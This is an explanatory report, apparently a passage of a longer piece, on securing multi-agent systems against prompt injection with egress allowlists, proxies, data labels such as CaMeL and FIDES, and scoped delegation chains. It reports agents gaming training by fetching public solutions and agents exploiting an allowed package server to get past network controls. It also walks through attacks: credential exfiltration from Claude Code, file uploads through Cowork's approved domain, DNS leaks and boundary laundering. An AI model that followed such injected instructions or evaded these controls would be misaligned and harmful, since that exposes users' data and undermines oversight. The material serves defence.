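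In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that attack worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. Because the instructions came from the user, filters that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation, namely egress controls that block the upload and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach.

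### Which products start with the network closed

Several makers of programming agents have adopted this approach, with important exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands without network access unless the user enables it. But the list of permitted domains is a separate feature that is also off by default, so a user who enables network access without turning on the list gives Codex unrestricted outbound access.

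The code editor Cursor also blocked network access for sandboxed commands when it introduced its sandbox, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. Cursor later let users choose between their own list of domains, that list plus Cursor's defaults, and unrestricted access.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its list of permitted domains starts empty. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's web-fetching tool, local tool servers and several helper programs run outside it, and the domain list does not limit them. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can configure it not to start.

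Products sold as sandboxes also differ in how much network access they allow. NVIDIA's OpenShell refuses every connection unless the host, the port and the program making the call all match an entry in its policy. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks web traffic unless a rule explicitly allows it, and blocks all other protocols outright. E2B, which provides sandboxes for running agents' code, gives each one outbound internet access by default. A firm that moved its invoice team from Docker to E2B without changing any settings would give the team outbound internet access that Docker had blocked by default.

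### How one request leaves the sandbox

Suppose Mailer needs to send an approved payment notice to the firm's email provider. Its code runs in a sandbox with no network connection of its own. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains how to build this with a container. The operator starts the container with networking switched off and gives it one opening, a Unix socket, which is a special file that lets two programs on the same machine exchange data. The socket leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on Mailer's behalf. If Mailer's code tries to bypass the proxy, the connection fails.

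Before a computer can connect to the email provider, it has to look up the provider's network address using the domain name system (DNS). The lookup is itself an outbound message, because the query can reach a server run by whoever owns the domain. Lookups therefore need their own policy, since an injected worker could put stolen text in the name it looks up, and the text would leave even if a firewall refused the connection that followed.

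NVIDIA's red team recommends sending DNS lookups only to designated, trusted servers. Those servers also have to refuse names that are not on the allowlist, or they may forward the query to the attacker. In the container Anthropic describes, lookups fail, but the proxy can do them instead after checking the name.

The proxy and its rules must be somewhere Mailer can't change them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents that shared an administrator's shell inside a sandbox. The agents could rewrite almost any file there, so Zarov and colleagues kept the network rules in an outside proxy and in the policy of the system that runs the sandboxes. On a developer's own computer, the weak point is often a settings file. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from editing its settings, because such an edit could give a command more access. In Cursor, an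 allowlist set by a team administrator replaces the users' own lists.

Next, the proxy compares the request with its rules. The simplest rule names a host, such as the email provider's server. A stricter rule also names the method (whether the request fetches or sends data) and the path, which identifies a function on that host. Mailer's rule could permit sending a message but not reading the mailbox or changing its forwarding address.

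Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, which hides each request's method and path from the proxy. Claude Code's proxy normally decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name that the program inside the sandbox supplies. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to name an allowed host when it opens the connection and then reach a different one (domain fronting). To prevent this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Zarov and colleagues check every request in this way. A firm that does this has to install the proxy's certificate in each sandbox and protect a machine that can read all of its agents' traffic.

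If the name and request pass, the proxy checks which address the name leads to. An attacker who controls a domain can point it at an address inside the firm's network. One dangerous target is the cloud metadata service, which a rented cloud machine uses to look up information about itself, often including temporary credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead only to this service or to the user's own machine. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name returned. The current version still connects to a private company address if its name is on the list, and it skips the check when a corporate proxy handles the lookup.

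Codex also blocks private addresses, even when a domain name on its allowlist resolves to one. OpenAI cautions that a name's address can change between the check and the connection, a trick known as DNS rebinding. Fully preventing this would require the proxy to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises firms that expect hostile DNS servers to add a second control lower in the network.

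The credential proxy described earlier adds the request's password or key only at this point, outside the sandbox. Claude Code can also give sandboxed programs a placeholder that looks like a key, which its proxy replaces with the real one only on requests to named hosts. If the proxy isn't set up to decrypt traffic, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the real key stays safe. Some designs leave a key inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a design in which the agent's code can read one key, but that key can only be used to connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

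Finally, the proxy keeps a log. When OpenShell blocks a connection, it records the host, port, program and reason. This log of blocked connections misses data leaked through a permitted host, although NVIDIA calls it a complete record of attempts to steal data. A firm using OpenShell therefore needs to log successful requests too.

Many products ask a person to approve any destination that isn't on the allowlist. In NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which uses OpenShell, the operator approves or refuses each unlisted request as it happens, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. The company's red team says software should never remember such an approval, because an attacker could later use a permission granted for a good reason. Claude Code is more lenient. One approval allows the host for the rest of the session, and the user can also allow it permanently.

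### Why the rules name hosts instead of addresses

Traditional firewalls filter traffic by numerical network address. This works for a database that stays on one machine, but a cloud service may answer from many addresses and change them without notice. If the firm allows only the service's current addresses, Mailer may stop working when they change. If it allows the provider's whole address range, Mailer can also reach all other customers' services in that range, possibly including the attacker's.

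Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, therefore uses rules based on host names. It blocks all traffic in both directions by default. An agent may reach the name-lookup service, a gateway that checks its tool calls, and one address for its model. It has no direct route to the system that controls the machines. Sandboxes for agent-written code normally have no external access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it.

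The sample policy in that design restricts which hosts the agent may connect to but lets it look up any domain name, so a hijacked agent could still send out small amounts of data in its lookups. Podala Narasimha offers the policy as an illustration, and a firm that used it could close this gap by limiting lookups to the names on its allowlist.

The major cloud companies also support name-based rules to different degrees. The built-in network policy on Amazon's Kubernetes service does not support host names, so a firm has to install additional software or send all traffic through a proxy. Microsoft charges extra for name filtering and warns that performance may drop above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each group of containers. Google's version accepts at most 50 addresses per name. On all three, a firm can arrange a private connection to its model provider, so the rule can use a private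 address instead of a public one.

### An allowlist for each invoice worker

A single list for the whole team would have to include every destination that any worker needs, and an injected Reader could then use Mailer's connection to the email provider. Separate lists avoid this. The invoice firm's lists might look like this:

| Worker | Inside the firm | On the internet | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
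| Reader | Read the invoice mailbox; submit the invoice form | Nothing | Cannot send or forward mail |
| Ledger | Read supplier records; create payment drafts | Nothing | Cannot approve or make a payment |
| Researcher | Save research notes | Fetch pages from the company register and known suppliers' websites | Cannot log in to any site |
| Mailer | Read approved drafts | Use the email provider's sending function | Can write only to suppliers' recorded addresses |

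Two of the four workers need no internet access for their tools. Researcher is the hardest to restrict, because a fixed list of sites rules out much of the web it was meant to search. Limiting it to fetching pages would still let data leak, because, as Willison pointed out, any web request can carry data to an outside server. If the firm wants Researcher to browse freely, its best protection is to keep confidential data out of the tasks and notes that Researcher sees. The firm could also have Researcher search a stored copy of the web. Codex's search tool does this by default, using an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages.

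Whether a firm can apply separate lists depends on the product. In Claude Code, an agent's subagents run in the same process and share its sandbox settings, so a team of them would have one list. To apply separate lists, the firm would have to run each worker separately, for instance in its own container. Docker's *Policies* distinguishes between network rules for one sandbox and rules for all of them. Docker also blocks direct traffic between sandboxes, with no setting to permit it, so an injected Reader could not use Mailer as a relay by connecting to it over the network. These rules do not affect the text that the orchestrator passes between the two agents.

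Each worker also needs access to a model. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can contact the model itself, and the sandbox doesn't need a connection to it. Otherwise the firm has to let the sandbox connect to the model provider, whose address may also offer many other services.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework for testing programming agents without letting them tamper with their scores. An agent in SplitBench has at most two routes to the outside network. A proxy admits the domains that the task allows, and a separate relay carries requests to the model. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model to produce text, and it adds the provider's key itself. This restriction blocks the provider's file storage, where an agent could leave data for somebody to collect. It also blocks web search and other tools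 that run on the provider's servers, because their traffic would bypass the proxy. Firewall rules on the host stop the relay and the proxy from reaching internal addresses, even if an attacker takes them over.

Of 307 completed attempts by an adversarial agent to cheat SplitBench, none succeeded through a flaw in the framework. But the agent was instructed not to attack the relay or the proxy and not to post data to outside services, so the attempts did little to test the network controls. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for those controls separately.

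### Rules that change during a job

Some jobs need the internet only at the beginning. A programming agent, for example, may have to download software but can then work offline. Codex's cloud version therefore has two phases. During setup, it can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts work, the system removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, turns off internet access. If the agent later follows an injected instruction, it can't retrieve those secrets or, if access is off, connect to the internet.

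Zarov and colleagues developed a more precise network restriction after their agents kept finding answers online. They were training the agents on programming tasks from real software projects, whose solutions were often already public. When they removed the solutions from the project history in the sandbox, the agents searched the network instead. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the proposed fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team could not always switch off the network, because setup had to download projects and install software.

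Each sandbox has its own ordered list of rules that allow or deny particular hosts, paths and methods, followed by prepared entries for common software registries. The proxy refuses everything else and returns the reason immediately, so programs don't hang waiting for a reply. The list can change while the sandbox is running. Setup runs under one policy, and the system switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. It waits until the new policy is in force and closes every connection opened under the old one, because an agent could otherwise keep using a route that the new policy forbids.

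Even a respectable registry could supply the answers. A public server for Go programming language packages, for instance, offered later versions of the same projects, including copies under other owners' names. Zarov and colleagues had to block those paths before allowing access to the rest of the server. They were trying to stop agents from finding answers rather than from leaking secrets, and they do not report how many fetches succeeded under the new rules. Still, the agents had a strong incentive to find openings and found several on hosts that looked safe. A firm can introduce similar rules gradually by using what Zarov and colleagues call audit mode, which records the requests a policy would refuse without blocking them.

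### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

The main objection to egress control is that data can leave through a destination the firm has approved. This happened in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that confines an agent's code to a virtual machine. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it.

A third party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could put a malicious file in the folder a user had connected. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved and no rule restricted which account could receive the files. The attack worked without escaping the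 virtual machine or connecting to a forbidden host.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that an agent can reach through that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When the company approved its own API so that Claude could use a model, it also approved file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, said that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated". The Cowork case shows that this claim is too strong for a proxy that checks only the destination. The current Claude Code documentation warns that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary, and that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data be stolen through it.

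Many popular domains have the same weakness. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a company that researches threats to AI products, looks at the ones that firms most often approve:

| Approved destination | Why firms allow it | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A public software registry | To install packages | Anyone with a free account can publish a package and read what others publish |
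| GitHub | To download code | An agent can upload data to a public project and fetch an attacker's further instructions |
| Google Docs | To read the firm's documents | The same domain accepts answers to forms that an attacker has created |
| Every address under a cloud company's domain | To reach one server or storage area | Any customer, including the attacker, can open another one there |

Google's forms accept answers through an ordinary link, so a rule that allows only fetching would not necessarily stop that leak. Cloud services are easier to handle, because the firm can approve its own server's exact name instead of the whole domain. PromptArmor advises asking whether an attacker could receive data at any given domain, either through a personal address or by supplying a key to an account. Ready-made lists therefore deserve caution. Docker's Balanced preset, for example, allows package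 managers, code hosts and common cloud services, which are the kinds of destination PromptArmor warns about.

An approved service may also have security flaws. Houlamy and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI got past network controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in a package server they were allowed to use.

### Binding requests to the right account

Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem by checking whose credentials a request carries as well as where it is going. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also rejects certain headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

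The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer's software. This departs from the usual advice to keep the proxy outside the agent's boundary. The fix therefore works only if the agent's code does not gain enough control of the virtual machine to interfere with the proxy.

The invoice firm can use the same idea with its email provider. Mailer's proxy should reject or replace any key that arrives from the sandbox, so that every message goes out through the firm's account. A proxy that adds the firm's key only when none is present would protect that key but still pass a request carrying the attacker's. The firm can also restrict the path so that the key works only for sending messages. Supporters of egress control can fairly answer the Cowork objection by saying that the allowlist was too coarse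 and engineers can make it finer. But finer rules take more work, because the firm has to write them for each service and update them when the service changes.

Checks on individual requests are also limited when a service accepts free text. An injected Mailer could write to an approved supplier, through the firm's own account and the permitted sending function, and include another supplier's bank details in the message. If the attacker is that approved supplier, or has broken into its mailbox, the attacker receives the details even though the message passes every check on host, method, path, account and recipient. The same problem arises with a support ticket, a comment on a public software project or a search query. Houlamy and colleagues describe a gap between the destinations that a proxy admits and the operations that a task needs. Checks on individual requests narrow this gap, but the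 proxy can't use them to determine whether a sentence in a permitted message is confidential.

The firm can remove most of the free text from routine messages. Mailer could choose a template and supply only an invoice number and a date, and ordinary software would fill in the rest from the correct supplier's record. This works for acknowledgements but not for delivery disputes, which somebody has to explain in prose.

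The connection to the model is harder to restrict because it has to carry whatever text the agent is working with. Podala Narasimha lists it as a risk even when everything else is closed. SplitBench's relay keeps an agent from using the provider's other services, but the provider still receives the supplier records that Ledger reads. The firm has to rely on its contract with the provider, remove sensitive details before they reach the model, or run a model on its own machines.

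Egress control also does little about harm that doesn't require data to leave the network. After a prompt injection, Ledger can still draft a payment to the wrong account through a service it is supposed to use. NVIDIA's red team excludes false or manipulated output from its guidance and leaves users responsible for checking the output. Restricting outbound access therefore works better against theft than against fraud. Even to stop theft, the proxy would need information showing that the bank details in Mailer's message came from another supplier's record. Rules attached to the data are meant to preserve that information.

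## The case for rules that follow the data

Tighter compartments would not stop an injected Mailer from sending one supplier's bank details to another. The leak combines two permissions that Mailer needs for its job: reading bank details, to write payment notices, and sending email. Some researchers therefore consider a boundary around a network or a team too coarse, and attach the restrictions to the data instead.

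*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that a sandbox controls only whether an agent can access information. Limiting what the agent then does with that information requires information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where it goes. The paper examines eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, and finds a failure to control information flow in each.

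Data can leak this way without an attacker. *Information-flow control*, an article by Microsoft researchers, describes a user called Alex who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't entitled to see them yet, has also written. The agent could read both emails and reply to both people. Under information-flow control, each email carries a list of permitted readers. Priya's email lists Alex and Priya, and Marco's lists Alex and Marco. Anything the agent writes after reading both emails can go only to people on both lists. Only Alex is on both, so the agent can't answer Marco without asking first.

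In the invoice team, each supplier's bank details would carry a list of who may receive them, limited to the firm's accounts staff and that supplier. Software would then block any message sending those details to another supplier, even one Mailer is normally allowed to write to.

### How a label blocks a tool call

Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental version of this for Python. Each piece of content carries an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is public, private or "user identity". User identity is the most sensitive level and covers personal data and credentials. When an agent combines content, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

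Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read reports, read and write project files, and post public comments. An attacker files a report containing instructions for the agent to open a file of secrets and post its contents.

1. The agent fetches the report. The tool that reads it labels the whole text untrusted and public, including the planted instructions.
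2. The text enters the agent's context, which becomes untrusted.
3. The model obeys and opens the secrets file. The framework permits this, but the file's contents are private, so the context is now both untrusted and private.
4. The model tries to post the secrets. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

If the planted text had been an instruction to overwrite a file, the framework would have refused it because the file-writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context. Neither refusal depends on the model detecting the attack, because ordinary software keeps the labels and compares them with each tool's rules.

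The protection depends on somebody labelling the sources correctly. Microsoft's documentation says the framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public by default, while *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the Microsoft post that announced the feature, says it treats them as trusted and public. Either way, if the invoice firm forgot to label its supplier database, the framework would treat the bank details as public and let Mailer send them to anyone.

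Many agents have nothing comparable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The current work builds largely on two research systems from 2025. One is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's and divides an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, explains the design. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model has no tools and extracts information from untrusted content when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the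 tags against a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice can therefore change a value, such as the amount, but can't add a step to the program.

Splitting the models would not be enough. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that planted text can still corrupt the data used in a legitimate step, for example by supplying the wrong address for an email. The tags and policies are meant to catch this.

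The other system, FIDES, is the basis for the feature in Agent Framework. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it keeps a single planning model but hides some tool results from it. If a result would make the context more restricted, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents and limit the answer to, for example, yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted source, because one bit leaves little room for an attack.

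FIDES can also set different rules for different parts of a tool call. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. Ledger's drafting tool could require the account number to come from the supplier's record but take the amount from the invoice. A false account number on an invoice could then never enter a draft, however Reader passed it on, but a false amount still could.

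Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policies off. With policies on, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly or that the policies allowed. But the checks had a large effect on ordinary work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

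| Set-up | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent did badly with checks because labels spread. Once it had read one untrusted item, its whole context was labeled untrusted and it could no longer use most of the useful tools. Hiding results in variables restored some of the lost performance, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, restored more by using the variables better. But some tasks are incompatible with the policy. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

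### When labels spread too far

Researchers call this problem label creep. Microsoft lists it among the current limitations of Agent Framework, where one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. The company is considering labels that apply to single messages or fade as the agent condenses its context.

Several later designs try to restrict agents less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent keep its tools until it reads untrusted data, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model never has tools. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an earlier system that works out which parts of the context influenced an answer and labels the answer accordingly. This lets the agent do more, but if the system misjudges the influence, an attacker's text loses the label meant to contain it.

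Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a much larger loss on newly generated test cases. CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but scored only 27.5 per cent for utility. Another defence let 7.5 per cent of attacks through and scored 90 per cent. A firm might reasonably choose the looser defence for an agent that can do little harm. For an agent that drafts payments, the lower attack rate matters more, provided that the agent can still do its job.

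Labels also miss information that an agent reveals by its choices. Suppose Mailer sends a reminder only to suppliers whose accounts are under review. The reminder may contain no confidential text, but anyone who receives it learns that a review is under way. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee because preventing them would mean blocking almost every public action after an agent reads a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the omission and argues that an attacker can make such leaks efficient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that refusals can leak too. An attacker who sees the contents of a blocked request may learn the data that the block was protecting.

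*SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep working across many requests, tracks choices as well as data. If a confidential value decides whether a step runs, the step inherits the value's restrictions. CaMeL has a strict mode for the same purpose. Both address leaks that tracking data alone would miss, but they also make labels spread faster.

### Labels that get lost between agents

In a team, the labels have to survive each hand-off. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the labels can be lost even if CaMeL protects every agent. They built a team from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted database record contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

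The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the record as untrusted data, but the orchestrator then pasted the summary into the task it gave the notification agent. CaMeL trusts an agent's user request, and the notification agent's request came from the orchestrator. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of its task and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The invoice team would have the same weakness if its orchestrator pasted Reader's form into Ledger's instructions.

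They also proved that the flaw is general. It affects any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another. In any such hierarchy, some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure alone.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each hand-off between agents two channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction channel but never sees the values from tools, which travel in a data channel with their tags attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none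 with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering.

CaMeL itself caused most of the drop in completed tasks. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extra channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Agents usually failed because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If a firm already accepts the drop from CaMeL, protecting the hand-offs reduces task completion only a little further.

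Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests with no confidentiality policies, so the results show that planted text did not redirect the agents, but not that the agents kept secrets while following a legitimate plan. Multi-CaMeL also inherits gaps in CaMeL's interpreter, which sometimes fails to detect that an untrusted value influenced a choice.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

A system can also track what agents have done instead of labelling everything they read. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain, a record of how authority passes from a person to an orchestrator, then to a worker and its tools. Software outside the models keeps the record and checks each action against it. For instance, if an agent has read confidential files, the software can block it from sending anything outside the company.

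Muruaga describes this as a coarse form of label tracking. It is easier to add to an existing system because nobody has to label individual values. But it can't distinguish a harmless message from one that contains a secret.

Each agent has a scope, written S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may perform.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle.
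- X is the set of pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session.

When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's scope with the standing scope for the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets, and ∪ keeps everything that appears in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink as work moves down the chain, while prohibitions pile up. Here is how this might work when the invoice firm's orchestrator delegates to Mailer, whose standing role is broader than this job requires:

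| Part of the scope | Orchestrator | Mailer's standing role | Mailer for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: resources | Supplier records, payment drafts, email service | Payment drafts, email service, customer list | Payment drafts, email service |
| A: actions | Read records, draft payment, read draft, send email | Read draft, send email, delete email | Read draft, send email |
| D: data classes | Internal, confidential | Public, internal, confidential | Internal, confidential |
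| X: forbidden pairs | Read records + send email | Send email + delete email | Both pairs |

Mailer loses access to the customer list and the power to delete email because the orchestrator had neither and so could not pass them on. The list of pairs still includes the one involving deletion, although Mailer can no longer violate it.

The Chain also sets a budget with six limits, including the number of delegations, the number of irreversible actions and the total blast radius. To measure blast radius, the firm scores each resource from 0 to 1 by how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo and how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's examples include 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.78 for sending external email.

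Suppose the orchestrator's blast-radius limit is 3.0 and the session has already used 0.72. By default, Muruaga multiplies the limit by 0.7 at each delegation, so Mailer's limit is 2.1. Mailer also inherits the 0.72 already used, which leaves 1.38. If each use of a resource adds its score to the amount used, reading a payment draft (0.40) and sending one notice (0.78) leaves 0.20, so an injected Mailer could not send a second email.

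### What the theorem proves

Muruaga defines an agent's maximum blast radius as the resources in its scope that it can still afford:

BR = { r in R : blast(r) ≤ limit − spent }

By the monotonicity theorem, this set never grows from one agent to the next down the chain. The recipient's R is a subset of the delegator's because the software formed it by intersection. The recipient's limit is no higher than the delegator's, and it starts with at least as much already spent, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits within the recipient's remaining budget therefore also fits within the delegator's. Everything in the recipient's BR is thus also in the delegator's, and the same argument applies at every later delegation.

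The theorem holds only if everyone in the chain uses the same resource scores, limits never rise, and what the chain has already used counts against each recipient's limits. It also assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the software that keeps the record. The theorem follows mostly from its definitions, and it does not guarantee that the blast radius is small. If a firm gives every worker the same broad role and does not lower the limits, the blast radius can stay the same along the whole chain.

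The theorem also covers only authority, not the influence of a worker's output on other agents. If Ledger acts on a false form from Reader, Reader's BR does not include the damage.

A second theorem deals with forbidden combinations. Assume that every harmful outcome requires some pair of actions, that X includes at least one such pair for each outcome, and that the software checks actions one at a time. Then no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome, because the software records one action of the pair before it checks the other. Muruaga also allows longer ordered sequences to be forbidden, so the software can catch an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and then sends the file to a colleague, even if no two of those steps form a forbidden pair.

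This rule would block legitimate work in the invoice team, because the software checks each action against the whole session's history. Ledger has to read supplier records to draft a payment, and "read records + send email" is a forbidden pair, so Mailer could not send the payment notice afterwards. The firm could declare before the session starts that the job needs both actions, but this would also lift the prohibition for an injected Mailer. The firm could instead run Mailer in a separate session, but the Chain doesn't carry the history across sessions, and Muruaga confirms that an attacker can evade the check by splitting an attack between two sessions. Reader lists would handle this case better, because they would let Mailer send a supplier only its own bank details.

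### How the Chain performed

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances, including attacks, delegation scenarios and measurements of ordinary work. In 609 of them, taken from AgentDojo, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so these results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the injection. Another 1,454, from the benchmarks InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, checked attack calls against the rules without running a model.

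| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the Chain | Success with it | What mainly stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Declared purpose |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% | Declared purpose |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
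| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% | Partly outside the design |

The "declared purpose" lists the resources and actions that the task should need, and is fixed before the session begins. It accounts for the drop in destruction and manipulation, which neither theorem covers. It works less well when an attack resembles the task. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four were able to delete files because Muruaga had not included reading and deleting among the forbidden pairs.

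An incomplete list can let attacks through. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the InjecAgent rules, successful data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. Misclassified tools can also let attacks through. In Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were classified as tools that only write it. Each domain's list has only three to nine pairs, but its author has to think of every harmful outcome in advance. Muruaga suggests measuring the share of known outcomes that a list covers, but this can't reveal an outcome that nobody considered.

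The checks took less than a millisecond, but they stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of an AgentDojo task and an attack. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. With approvals, the loss ranged from zero on travel tasks to 13 points on Slack tasks.

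Muruaga also tested Progent, a rival system that enforces hand-written rules on tool calls. Like the Chain, Progent stopped every attack in the comparison, and its task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher. The results support enforcing strict rules outside the model, but they don't show that the Chain's design is better than Progent's.

Muruaga, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, wrote the rules, chose how to classify the tools and designed the 23 attacks meant to defeat the system. The rules were also written for the benchmarks used to test them, and there is no data from a working company. Muruaga has published the code and results, so other researchers can repeat the tests with their own rules and attacks.

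The high rate of direct harm in InjecAgent matters most for the invoice team. These attacks needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to perform. Drafting a payment with a false account number is such an attack, because drafting payments is Ledger's job and involves no forbidden combination of actions. Muruaga leaves it to other systems to check what a call contains. A label rule that accepts account numbers only from the supplier's record would block the draft. *APPA* (2026) combines both methods by labeling data and keeping a log of past actions that a tool's rules can use.

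## The case for lighter limits with supervision and quarantine

Compartments, allowlists and data labels restrict an agent before anything has gone wrong, so they hinder ordinary jobs as well as hijacked ones. A firm can instead give agents fairly broad access, supervise them, and quarantine the affected ones when an alert comes. The case for this is that current models resist most injections, many useful tasks need broad access, and a firm can often stop a fault before it does most of its damage.

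Suppose a supplier complains that the invoice firm paid the wrong amount. To find out why, an agent may need the original email, the supplier's record, the delivery notes and months of correspondence. Nobody can list those sources until the investigation is under way, so it is hard to write narrow permissions in advance. Anthropic says programming agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network. It also argues that not deploying agents means giving up more as they learn to do the work of a person or a team, and that the trade-off now strongly favours adoption if developers can make the products safe.

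### How well current models resist injection

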